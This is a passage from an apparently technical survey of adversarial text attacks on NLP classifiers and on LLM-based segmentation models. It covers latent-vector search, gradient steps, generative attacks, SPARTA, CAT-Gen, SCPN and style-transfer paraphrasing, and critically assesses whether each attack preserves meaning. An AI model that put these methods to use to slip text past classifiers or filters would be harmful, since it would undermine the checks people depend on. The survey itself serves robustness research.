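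The training data were sentences of up to ten words from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 human-written sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The attack rewrites only the hypothesis.

### Two search procedures

The attack is black-box, so it has no gradients to follow and works by sampling. The simpler procedure widens the search step by step:

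1. Compute z′ = I(x) and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors whose distance from z′ lies between r and r + Δr. Decode each one and submit it to the victim model.
3. If no answer changes, increase r by Δr and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the successful text whose vector is closest to z′.

For text, N was 100 and Δr was 0.01. At those settings, reaching a distance of 0.26 takes 26 rounds, or 2,600 queries for one sentence.

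The second procedure searches from coarse to fine, starting with samples from a wide range of distances. If any samples change the answer, the distance of the closest one becomes the new outer limit. If none do, the procedure raises the inner limit to the midpoint and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrower than Δr, it searches inwards from the outer limit in thin shells and stops after a set number of consecutive unsuccessful shells. Zhao and colleagues found this procedure about four times faster than the first, with similar results.

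Neither procedure is guaranteed to find the nearest code. A hundred random directions cover very little of a 100-dimensional space, so the distance found is only an upper bound on the smallest distance.

The search keeps widening until it finds an adversarial sentence, so a success rate would not be very informative. Zhao and colleagues instead report how far the code had to move. They also ran a small human study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question.

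| Victim model | Test accuracy | Average distance | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 62.0% | 0.12 | not asked | not asked |
| LSTM (reads words in order) | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM (follows the parse tree) | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

They conclude that the distance can serve as a measure of robustness, since more accurate models required larger changes. This also makes accurate models harder to attack. The search had to go almost twice as far against the best of the three models, and readers found the resulting sentences much less similar to the originals. They did not check whether the correct labels still applied to the changed sentences.

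### What a small distance preserves

In one of their examples, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling." and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog." The correct label is contradiction. The search found a different hypothesis for each victim model:

| Victim model | New hypothesis | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | The man is walking by the dog. | Entailment |
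| LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | Entailment |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | Neutral |

Only the second is close to a paraphrase. In the first, the man merely passes a dog. The third mentions neither a dog nor a walk, although its code was the nearest the search found that changed TreeLSTM's output.

If the hypothesis is still about the man at the grill, all three still contradict the premise, so the victim models' new answers are wrong and the attack has worked. But the small distance contributes little to this success. Most statements about what a man at a grill is doing would be false, so almost any rewrite could still contradict the premise.

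Other labels are less likely to remain correct when the search changes a sentence. In another example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees." and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods.", so the correct label is neutral. The search against TreeLSTM changed the hypothesis to "The man is lost in a bed.", and the model's answer changed to contradiction. A man walking among trees is not in a bed, so the new answer is correct and the text is not an adversarial example.

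The neighbours of a sentence give some idea of what the code does preserve. Zhao and colleagues found that sentences near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include ones in which the man plays an acoustic guitar, plays an accordion or plays "with an elephant". The sentence pattern stays much the same while the object changes, which is the opposite of what an attack needs if it is supposed to keep content and vary style.

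The method works better when the test does not depend on the original sentence. Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Translate, looking for English sentences whose German translation lacked one of two verbs. Starting from a sentence about people eating in a dim restaurant, the search reached "People sitting in a living room eating", and the German translation left out "eating". The change of scene didn't matter, because the error is a mismatch between the new sentence and its own translation.

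### Using the victim model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can learn or calculate how to change the code instead of sampling changes at random. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) trained a second encoder that outputs an altered code directly. They trained it to produce codes that stay in the region that real data occupy and whose decoded samples fool the victim model while staying within a set distance of the original.

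They compared 20 of their SNLI examples with 20 from the method of Zhao and colleagues. Readers judged 60.4 per cent of the first set similar in meaning to the original, against 56.3 per cent of the second. With so few examples and different victim models, the difference is too small to show that the learned move preserves meaning better.

Dia and colleagues also list outputs that their method wrongly counted as adversarial. For the premise "A skier.", the method rewrote the hypothesis "Someone is skiing" as "Man is skiing", and the victim model changed its answer from entailment to neutral. Neutral is correct, since the skier could be a woman.

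Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, use a single gradient step. With encoder E, decoder D and z = E(x), the altered code is

z* = z + ε · sign(∇_z ℓ(f(D(z)), y)),

where ℓ is the victim model's loss. Each number in the code moves by ε, here 0.05, in whichever direction the gradient indicates will increase that loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers.

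To make distances between codes reflect meaning, they trained the encoder and decoder together with a small classifier that predicts the label from z. The training loss is R + λL, where R is the reconstruction loss and L the classifier's loss. Their victim model sorts news stories into four topics with 90 per cent accuracy. The success totals by original topic are 15 per cent for world news, 25 for business, 28 for sport and 33 for science and technology. In nearly all the successful attacks on sports stories, the victim model labelled the story as world news.

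An attempt counts as a success if the victim model assigns the unaltered reconstruction D(z) the same topic as x but assigns D(z*) a different one. Neither condition requires the text to keep the original story.

### Generating text without an original

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, generate adversarial texts without starting from original sentences. They choose a class, such as negative, to serve as the correct label y, then generate a text that people should read as negative but the victim model labels positive. Training the generator still requires labelled reviews, but afterwards the attacker can produce any number of texts.

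Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives a code z and a vector for the desired class. They first train it to reconstruct reviews and then continue with the loss

J = J_VAE + φ · J_adv + Σₖ J_disc(k).

J_adv is low when the victim model gives the wrong label, and φ sets its weight. Computing J_adv during training requires the victim model's gradients. Picking a discrete word blocks gradients, so the victim model receives a weighted mixture of word vectors instead. J_disc(k) comes from a discriminator for class k, which learns to tell real reviews of that class from generated ones while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart.

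After training, the attacker draws z from a standard normal distribution, picks a class and decodes the two into text. This needs no further access to the victim model. The same generator can also alter existing reviews, and succeeded on 87.1 per cent of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8 per cent of longer ones from IMDB. It took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger, an attack that misspells and replaces words.

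Ren and colleagues tested the discriminators by training the generator without them. They judged validity themselves on samples of 100 texts.

| Data | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Reported perplexity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

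The version without discriminators has the highest success rate but is nearly useless. The easiest way to make the victim model classify a positive review as negative is to add "bad" to it, but readers then consider it negative too. The discriminators discourage this because such a text no longer resembles real positive reviews. The perplexity figures look very low because the paper's formula leaves out the exponential. If the logarithms are natural, 2.79 and 7.32 correspond to perplexities of about 16 and 1,500.

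A generator that often produces text of the wrong class will also appear to fool the victim model. Before any adversarial training, the victim model's prediction differed from the intended class for 10.3 per cent of the generated Rotten Tomatoes texts and 20.1 per cent of the IMDB texts. Some of these mismatches may have been the generator's errors rather than the victim model's.

### Reinforcement learning around the original code

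*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger autoencoder and a search that learns from its earlier attempts. It targets reasoning segmentation models rather than classifiers. These models take an image and an indirect question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the relevant part of the image. The attack paraphrases the question so that the model marks the wrong area.

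The autoencoder is SONAR, a multilingual model with about a billion parameters that turns a sentence into one vector. For each question, the attack goes through these steps:

1. Encode the question as z₀, and set the mean μ of a normal distribution to z₀.
2. Draw 32 vectors from the distribution, which has a separate variance for each number in the vector.
3. Decode each vector into a question, run the victim model on it and compute the reward.
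4. Adjust the mean and the variances to make vectors with better-than-expected rewards more likely.
5. Save the question decoded from μ, and return to step 2.

The reward is −IoU. IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the model's mask and the correct mask share, divided by the area they cover together, so a worse mask earns a higher reward. The adjustment uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the distribution can gain from changing in one update. The loss also includes

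λ_sim · ‖μ − z₀‖²,

which is the term for semantic fidelity. Like the definition of Zhao and colleagues, it assumes that a nearby code has a similar meaning.

Besides using this term, Zinkovich and colleagues filter the questions after the search. They keep a question only if the language model Qwen3-32B gives it the top score as a paraphrase, its capitalisation and final punctuation match the original's, and its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.825. They then choose the remaining question that reduces IoU the most.

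They attacked six versions of three models, using 300 samples from each of two datasets. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the attack found an accepted paraphrase that reduced IoU by at least 10 per cent. PAIR, the strongest comparison method on most models, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the question, guided by the victim model's score.

| Victim model | PAIR, LLMSeg-40k | SPARTA, LLMSeg-40k | PAIR, ReasonSeg | SPARTA, ReasonSeg |
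|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 22.5 | 42.4 | 23.4 | 40.8 |
| LISA-explanatory 7B | 25.5 | 42.5 | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| LISA 13B | 21.0 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| LISA-explanatory 13B | 21.8 | 40.8 | 19.9 | 32.8 |
| LISA++ 7B | 14.0 | 23.9 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| GSVA 13B | 29.5 | 44.5 | 25.4 | 37.0 |

SPARTA did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin, but it also had more attempts. Its listed settings allow 100 rounds of 32 samples, or 3,200 queries per question, whereas PAIR had ten rounds of rewriting. The results show that searching the code works, but not that it would beat a language model given the same number of queries.

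The acceptance test is also fairly lenient. On 310 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, its precision was 67 per cent, so about a third of the paraphrases it accepted were invalid. Choosing the most damaging accepted question could raise that share, since a question whose meaning has changed is especially likely to produce the wrong mask. Zinkovich and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not guarantee valid paraphrases and that some sound unnatural.

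### What diffusion models add

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. To generate a sample, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time. With text, the process can add noise to the latent code, to the word vectors, or to the words themselves by masking some of them.

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys attacks built on diffusion models. A diffusion model can revise any position in a text at each step, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right and cannot change earlier words. Attackers can also vary the starting noise to get different candidates. On images, they can add a classifier's gradient at every step to steer the sample towards an error while the diffusion model keeps it realistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that does this directly for text.

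Their survey covers eighteen diffusion attacks on image classifiers and similar vision models, but only four that generate text. Three of the four target large language models. The other, by Qiu and colleagues, targets sentiment and topic classifiers. It trains a diffusion model on word vectors, with one loss to preserve meaning and another to fool a substitute classifier, in the hope that the generated text will also fool the real classifier. The survey could not report a success rate for this attack and describes this line of work as "essentially uncultivated". So there is little evidence yet on whether diffusion produces better adversarial examples against text classifiers.

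### When the decoder returns a different text

Every attack that starts by encoding a sentence x relies on its reconstruction, x̂ = D(E(x)). If the attacker leaves the code unchanged, the output is x̂, not x. When x̂ has a different meaning from x, the search starts from the wrong sentence, and a code's closeness to E(x) is no evidence that its decoded sentence is close to x.

The reconstructions of Sooksatra and colleagues are the clearest case of text keeping its topic but losing its story. A report on American cyclists winning medals in Athens became a story about cricket between India and Australia. A report on Burundi calling for sanctions against rebels became one about Israeli troops killing two Palestinians in Gaza. The added classifier rewards the encoder for preserving the topic, which was sport in the first report and world news in the second. Sooksatra and colleagues accept these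 reconstructions because the type of news is the same. This may be enough to preserve the label, but nobody could use such an attack to get a particular story past a filter.

Zhao and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem. They note that the search depends on an accurate inverter, and that further adjusting the inverted vector while keeping the GAN fixed improved their examples. SONAR reconstructs text better but still imperfectly, scoring 0.72 on BLEU-4 (where 1 is an exact match) for the ReasonSeg questions.

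Newer autoencoders have largely solved reconstruction. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) turned a small language model into an autoencoder that reproduced 97.4 per cent of news documents word for word, at lengths of up to 1,024 tokens. Its code has 256 vectors of 896 numbers each, about 229,000 numbers in all, while Zhao and colleagues searched among vectors of 100 numbers.

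Dia and colleagues found that as their decoder became more accurate, it became harder to generate sentences that differed from the original but kept its meaning. They also observed that small changes to the code may have no effect on the decoded sentence, while large ones can produce nonsense.

Some recent autoencoders are designed to decode the same text even when the latent vector changes slightly. *Cosmos* (2025) sets some of the numbers in each latent vector to zero during training, so that the model learns to recover the text from the rest. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports nearly perfect reconstruction without noise and an accuracy of about 0.92 under moderate noise. This tolerance helps diffusion models, because the latent vectors they generate are never exact. But an attacker has to move further from the original vector before the text changes, and the first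 change may not be a paraphrase.

### When distance does not follow meaning

An autoencoder can reconstruct every sentence perfectly even if sentences with nearby codes differ in meaning. Suppose the encoder gives sentence A the code a and sentence B the code b. If the encoder swapped the two codes and the decoder swapped them back, both sentences would still come out correctly, and the set of codes would be unchanged. A reconstruction loss therefore does not favour placing similar sentences close together, although the way networks learn may.

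*Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) found this problem in practice. When an adversarial autoencoder was trained on well-separated clusters of similar sequences, the clusters became mixed in the latent space. Randomly altering the inputs during training, while still requiring the original as output, restored the clusters. Similar inputs then have to lead to the same output, which encourages the encoder to place them together. But this similarity is between sequences of symbols, so "The man is walking his dog" and "The man is walking by the dog" count as similar despite their different meanings.

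Pathak and colleagues train their model to reproduce the text, to keep the codes close to a normal distribution and to stay close to the original language model's predictions. None of these objectives brings paraphrases together. SONAR's training is more suitable because it includes translation and a loss that brings equivalent sentences in different languages closer together. Zinkovich and colleagues found that paraphrases form clusters in SONAR's space, though less clearly as sentences get longer.

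They also found that one dimension of SONAR's code has a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length. The fidelity term penalizes moving the code far along that dimension, even if the result is a shorter sentence with the same meaning. Changing one word can alter who did what without incurring that penalty, because the length stays the same.

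## Changing one attribute or the syntax of a sentence

An attacker who moves a whole latent vector can't control which part of the meaning changes, so a sentence about a man walking his dog may become one about a man winning a race. The attacker can instead train a generator to change one thing chosen in advance, such as the product being reviewed or the structure of the sentence, and keep the rest. CAT-Gen changes attributes this way, and SCPN changes syntax.

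### How CAT-Gen changes the product

Wang and colleagues built CAT-Gen (Controlled Adversarial Text Generation) to attack a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The attribute is the product category, which has ten values, including books, games and kitchen goods. An encoder turns a review x into a vector z. A small network called the projector turns the review's category a into a second vector, c, with 256 numbers. Here c stands for the attribute, not the content.

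**Copying.** The decoder first learns to reproduce the review from both vectors, by minimising

L_copy = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; c, z).

This loss alone does not make the decoder use c, because z can also encode that the review is about a knife. CAT-Gen has no adversary to remove the category from z. Wang and colleagues also train an attribute classifier during this stage to predict the category from the text.

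**Changing the category.** They then replace c with c′, the code for a different category a′, and update the decoder to reduce

L_attr = −E[log q_A(a′ | D_τ(c′, z))],

where D_τ(c′, z) is the decoder's output and q_A is the probability that the attribute classifier gives to the new category. The loss is low when the output looks like a review of the new kind of product. The attribute classifier stays frozen. If it could change too, the two networks could reduce the loss by settling on an arbitrary signal, such as a stray word that always accompanies kitchen goods.

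To let gradients pass back to the decoder, the classifier receives a mixture of word vectors at each position, as in the generator of Ren and colleagues, with weights

wᵢ = exp((lᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((lⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Here lᵢ is the decoder's score for word i, gᵢ is random noise and τ is the temperature. If lᵢ + gᵢ is 2 for one candidate word and 1 for another, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.2. Lowering τ during training brings the mixtures closer to real words. Training was unstable, and the decoder sometimes repeated its input. A small projector helped. Randomly dropping about half of the numbers in the sentence vector also helped, and this probably makes copying harder.

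**Searching.** Finally, the attack decodes the review with every other category and picks the one that most raises the victim model's loss:

a* = argmax over a′ ≠ a of [−log p(y | x′ₐ′)],

where x′ₐ′ is the rewrite for category a′ and p(y | x′ₐ′) is the victim model's probability for the original label. If three rewrites leave that probability at 90, 60 and 20 per cent, the losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61, and the attack chooses the third. With ten categories there are nine rewrites to try. This step needs the victim model's confidence scores but not its gradients.

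Wang and colleagues used reviews of up to 25 tokens. They trained the attribute classifier on 60,000 reviews per category and the victim model, a convolutional network, on 160,000 reviews. The victim model was 91.9 per cent accurate on unaltered test reviews.

### Overlap and fluency

Wang and colleagues compared CAT-Gen's attacks with the original reviews and found a BLEU-4 score of 38.8, versus 68.9 for TextFooler and 64.3 for NL-adv, another word-swapping attack. They treat a low score as a sign of diversity, since a review of a different product needs different words. But a generator that lost the reviewer's opinion would also score low, so a low score alone doesn't show that the variety is useful.

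CAT-Gen's perplexity was about a quarter lower than NL-adv's under each of three language models, and lower than TextFooler's under two of them. This shows only that CAT-Gen tends to be more fluent than two attacks that often produce awkward text. Its own output can also be awkward, as in a published example that begins "good fabric, no thin."

### Whether the sentiment survives

None of the losses used to train the generator measures sentiment. The copying loss trains the decoder to keep the original words, while the attribute loss rewards any change that makes the text resemble the new category. However, Wang and colleagues balanced the category data by sentiment, so the attribute classifier cannot learn, for example, that favourable reviews are usually about books.

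Wang and colleagues print three successful attacks in full. The most questionable change in each is as follows:

| New category | Original wording | New wording | Victim model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to phone | only switched because i got tired of the same old knife | only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle | Positive to negative |
| Book to kitchen | lacking in good directions | covered in good directions | Negative to positive |
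| Movie to clothing | not as predictable as some | not as predictable as pictured | Positive to negative |

In the first example, the added word "problem" makes the label debatable, since the original reviewer had only grown bored with the knife. But the new review still begins "amazing case", so many readers would probably call it positive, though with less confidence.

The second rewrite turns a complaint into something like a compliment, although the review still opens with "not as helpful as i wanted". The third hardly changes the words that carry the opinion, but it does change whether they sound positive or negative. Not being predictable is good in a mystery, whereas a garment that is "not as predictable as pictured" sounds like a disappointment.

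Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* uses almost the same example, in which "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. *Sentiment Analysis* (2013) notes that the same sentence, "Go read the book", is favourable in a book review but unfavourable in a film review. A victim model may therefore be right to change its answer when the product changes.

### Label-irrelevant attributes as an assumption

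Wang and colleagues describe their attributes as irrelevant to the label by definition. But replacing the product in a review may still change the sentiment because people express sentiment differently in different domains, as Dredze and Pereira (2007) point out in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide a way to state the assumption exactly. Let x(a) be the review as its author would have written it if the product had belonged to category a, with everything else the same, including the author's opinion. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the category if

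f(x(a)) = f(x(a′)) for all categories a and a′.

CAT-Gen in effect searches for violations of this equation. But a changed answer is a violation only if the generated text is x(a′), the text the author would have written about another product, which nobody can observe.

Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts: one that the attribute does not influence, one that it influences but that has no causal link to the label, and one that involves both the attribute and the label. "Not as predictable" belongs to the third part, because the reviewer chose those words to praise a mystery. A reviewer equally pleased with a shirt might have praised its fit. To produce x(a′), a generator would have to replace the praise as well as the product.

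Balancing the training data doesn't solve this, because the same phrase can be praise in one category and criticism in another even if every category has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious in each application. The claim by Qi and colleagues that style is irrelevant to most tasks requires the same kind of judgement.

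### What CAT-Gen's results can establish

Wang and colleagues assume that each rewrite keeps the label of the original. They report no human judgements of the labels, so the validity of their attacks is unknown.

This affects the success figures first. Wang and colleagues plot the victim model's accuracy against the number of categories searched, with values from about 90 per cent down to about 78. That is an attack success rate of roughly 13 per cent, and the share of genuine adversarial examples could be lower. They add that accuracy is close to zero if they keep only the successful attacks, but that would be true of any attack.

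The search also favours rewrites that have changed the label. It selects for high loss against the original label, and an accurate victim model has a high loss when a review's sentiment has reversed. Suppose one rewrite in twenty reverses the sentiment, independently of the others. With nine rewrites per review, 37 per cent of reviews (1 − 0.95⁹) would then have at least one reversal. Reversals can therefore be rare among the generator's rewrites but common among the texts the attack selects.

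The transfer results have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks from each method, so the original victim model got all of them wrong. They then tested these texts on a retrained copy of the victim model and on an LSTM, a recurrent network.

| Attack | Accuracy of retrained model | Accuracy of LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| NL-adv | 82.9% | 80.5% |
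| CAT-Gen | 49.3% | 51.5% |

Lower accuracy means more of the attacks still succeed. About half of CAT-Gen's attacks work after retraining, compared with about 15 per cent of TextFooler's. Wang and colleagues conclude that CAT-Gen finds more robust weaknesses. But if a rewrite has changed the correct label, every good classifier will appear to get it wrong, and the attack will appear to transfer.

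A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let v be the validity of the attacks, and suppose that the retrained model reads every text with its ordinary accuracy p. It is marked correct on valid texts when it reads them properly and on invalid ones when it misreads them, so

measured accuracy = v·p + (1 − v)(1 − p).

With p = 0.919, a measured accuracy of 49.3 per cent requires v = 0.49. A retrained model with no special weakness would therefore still produce CAT-Gen's transfer result if about half of the rewrites had changed label. But the classifiers may well share a real weakness, so the result does not establish that half of the rewrites are invalid. Only human labels could distinguish the two explanations. Training on CAT-Gen examples greatly improves accuracy on further ones, but a classifier can learn the assumed labels whether or not they are correct, so this improvement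 does not show that the labels are right.

### Rewriting a sentence to fit a syntax tree

Syntax is safer to change, because a restructured paraphrase can keep the whole meaning. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a model called SCPN to write such paraphrases. It takes a sentence and a syntax tree and generates a paraphrase meant to follow that tree.

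The training pairs come from back-translation. A translation system took a large collection of English sentences with Czech counterparts and translated the Czech back into English, producing more than 50 million pairs of a sentence x₁ and its back-translation x₂. An automatic parser then produced a tree for each sentence. SCPN receives x₁ and the tree of x₂, and learns to produce x₂. Iyyer and colleagues also included the pairs in reverse, to reduce the influence of patterns typical of the translation system.

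The tree contains no words. For "She drove home." it is the sequence (S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.)), which describes a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP). To write word t, the decoder updates its state to

dₜ = LSTM([wₜ₋₁; rₜ; qₜ]),

where wₜ₋₁ represents the previous word, rₜ is a weighted average of the vectors for the words of x₁, and qₜ is a weighted average of the vectors for the tags of the target tree. The weights change at every step, so the decoder can draw on the part of the tree that matters for the next word.

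SCPN keeps a vector for every word and tag, so it does not have to compress the sentence into one latent vector. The target tree gives the decoder a different structure to follow, and no loss removes the old syntax from the encoded sentence. When Iyyer and colleagues trained a version without the tree, 38.6 per cent of its paraphrases had the same top-level structure as the original.

Few users could write out a full tree, so Iyyer and colleagues let them choose a template, which is the top two levels of one. When they gave SCPN only the template, it often produced short, formulaic sentences that lost the meaning, apparently because it relies on the full tree for the length and the order of clauses. They therefore added a second network, and the complete process is as follows:

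1. Parse the original sentence and choose a template, normally from the 20 most frequent in the training data.
2. Use the second network to expand the template into a full tree, based on the tree of the original.
3. Give the original sentence and the new tree to SCPN, which writes the paraphrase.
4. Discard the paraphrase if it shares too few word sequences with the original or if its sentence vector is less than 0.7 similar.

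Three crowd workers rated each of 100 filtered pairs to check the paraphrases. The comparison system was back-translation through Czech, with no control over syntax.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with full trees | 63.7% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| SCPN with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |

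Controlling syntax reduces quality only slightly in this test, although nearly a fifth of SCPN's template-based outputs still fail as paraphrases after filtering. The control is also partial. The top two levels of the output's tree matched the target in 64.5 per cent of cases when SCPN was given a full tree, and in 51.6 per cent when the tree was expanded from a template. Exact matching is a strict test, though, and many mismatches involve a single phrase.

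Some templates do not suit the sentence. Given one such template, SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "look at the time the thief comes". Other templates had no place for a clause in the original, and the paraphrase left it out.

### SCPN as an attack

Iyyer and colleagues tested the paraphrases on two tasks, with recurrent networks as the victim models. In SST, the model classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences, many of them complicated. In SICK, it classifies how two short, simple sentences relate, for example whether the first entails the second, and the attack rewrites only the first. For each text, the attack tried paraphrases from ten randomly chosen templates, while back-translation supplied its ten most probable outputs.

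They call an example broken if the victim model gets the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. They also asked crowd workers to label 100 adversarial texts from each method, with three workers per text.

| Task | Method | Examples broken | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

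The percentages of broken examples are shares of all texts, including those the victim model had already misclassified. The model was about 83 per cent accurate on the SST test set, so 41.8 per cent broken would correspond to an attack success rate of around 50 per cent.

SCPN keeps its advantage over back-translation after accounting for validity. Multiplying the two columns for SST gives roughly 32 per cent for SCPN and 14 per cent for back-translation. These products are approximate because a broken example may have several adversarial paraphrases, some valid and some not. It is also unclear how many of the mismatches reflect ordinary disagreement, because there are no labels from the same workers for the unaltered sentences.

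One successful attack changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The words and the sentiment are almost the same, so the victim model clearly made an error. Another attack dropped the adjectives "moody, heartbreaking" from praise for a film. In the paraphrase, the characters are still convincing, but much of the praise is gone.

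Specifying the syntax helps because the translation system often fails to produce varied paraphrases without it. When Iyyer and colleagues tried a decoding method designed to make its output more diverse, crowd workers judged 49 per cent of the results not to be paraphrases.

In a stricter test, Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) counted only texts that also fooled other models, stayed similar to the original and, according to human annotators, kept the original label. With these filters, SCPN's success rate on sentiment fell from 65.4 to 6.9 per cent.

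### Supervision and the size of the search

The two attacks need different kinds of data. CAT-Gen needs reviews with category labels, which online shops already have. It has no examples of the change it tries to make, because no one has collected pairs of reviews that express the same opinion of two different products, such as a knife and a phone case. SCPN has examples of the change it makes, since each of its training pairs expresses nearly the same meaning in two ways. These pairs give it some basis for preserving meaning, although they also contain translation and parsing errors.

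SCPN's data are harder to produce but less tied to one application. Iyyer and colleagues used the same kind of paraphrase model for film reviews and entailment, and trained it without labels from either task. To use CAT-Gen on entailment, an attacker would first have to find an attribute that could change without affecting whether one sentence follows from another.

CAT-Gen has only nine alternative categories and SCPN tried only ten templates, whereas a search through a continuous latent space can test thousands of candidates for one sentence. Having so few options makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it also makes it practical for people to check them all.

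Adding options carries a different risk for each method. CAT-Gen could vary several attributes at once, as its designers suggest. Ten categories combined with three levels of formality would give 29 alternatives to the original, but the attack would then require both attributes to be irrelevant to the label. SCPN could use more templates, but rare ones are less likely to fit a given sentence. *BITE* (2022) attributes the low quality of a related attack, which forces all sentences into one structure, to poor fit. That attack's texts had a label consistency of 0.62, compared with 0.80 for texts rewritten in another style.

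Training a new generator for every kind of change also takes a lot of resources. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from a pre-trained language model and steers it with control codes derived from the meaning of the sentence. Users can edit these codes and combine the edits, so one generator can make many kinds of change. An attacker would still have to decide which combinations leave the correct label unchanged.

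## Rewriting a text in another style

An attacker can change style more broadly than CAT-Gen or SCPN does, without category labels, syntax trees or a latent vector split into parts. One model rewrites the sentence in plain words, which should remove most of its style, and a second model rewrites the plain version in a new style. The plain sentence replaces the content vector c, and the choice of second model replaces the style vector s.

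### A plain sentence as the content code

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a system called STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing). They define style loosely as patterns of word choice and sentence structure among sentences that mean roughly the same. Sentiment is not a style by that definition, and they left it out of their tests.

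STRAP consists of a paraphraser P and a separate restyling model R_k for each style k. All of them are versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with further training. The process has four steps:

1. Train P on pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other.
2. Collect sentences in style k, such as lines from Shakespeare, and use P to write a plain version n = P(x) of each sentence x.
3. Train R_k to recover x from n, by minimising −Σₜ log p(xₜ | n, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).
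4. Restyle a new sentence x by computing x′ = R_k(P(x)).

Step 2 creates the training pairs, so nobody has to find the same sentence in two styles.

The method works only if P changes the wording substantially. If P copied a line of Shakespeare almost word for word, R_k would learn little except copying. Krishna and colleagues therefore kept only 75,000 of 50 million back-translated pairs. They discarded pairs that shared too many words, had the shared words in much the same order, or were too far apart in meaning according to a similarity model.

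They also tried skipping P and giving R_k the original sentence. For changes between formal and informal English, the share of outputs in the target style fell from 67.7 to 27.5 per cent, while the automatic similarity score rose from 72.5 to 78.5. The plain paraphrase therefore makes restyling far more effective but loses some of the meaning.

### What the plain sentence keeps and loses

To measure how much style P removes, Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise eleven styles, including tweets, song lyrics, romantic poetry and the Bible. It identified the style of 88.9 per cent of the original sentences but only 42.5 per cent of their plain paraphrases. Random guessing would be right about 9 per cent of the time. When they retrained the classifier on paraphrases, it reached 65.8 per cent, so the paraphrases, like latent vectors, still contained style that the first classifier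 had missed.

For an attacker, lost content matters more than leftover style. STRAP has an advantage here over a latent vector, because anyone can read the plain sentence and see what has gone missing. Krishna and colleagues print several failures with all three stages:

| Original | Plain paraphrase | Restyled version |
|---|---|---|
| The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon. | the machine is made of straw. | Machine made of straw. (tweet) |
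| well they offer classes out at uh Ray Hubbard | they're offering a course at Ray Hubbard's. | They do offer a course at the house of the Dukedom. (Shakespeare) |
| Knoxville aint for me | I'm not in Knoxville. | i don't know Knoxville (conversation) |

In the first example, P dropped the carbon before any restyling. In the second, P kept the place name, but the Shakespeare model replaced it with something that suited the style better. In the third, both models changed the meaning.

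Human raters accepted 76 per cent of STRAP's formality rewrites as paraphrases, compared with at most 24 per cent for two earlier systems. In that test, STRAP always chose the most likely next word. When it instead drew each word at random from the likelier candidates (p = 0.9), raters accepted 56.7 per cent. An attacker who wants many versions of one sentence needs some such randomness, and so must accept more changes of meaning.

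### How StyleAdv uses STRAP

Qi and colleagues turned STRAP into a black-box attack called StyleAdv. It uses five styles: Shakespeare, English tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry and song lyrics. For each text x, the attack goes through these steps:

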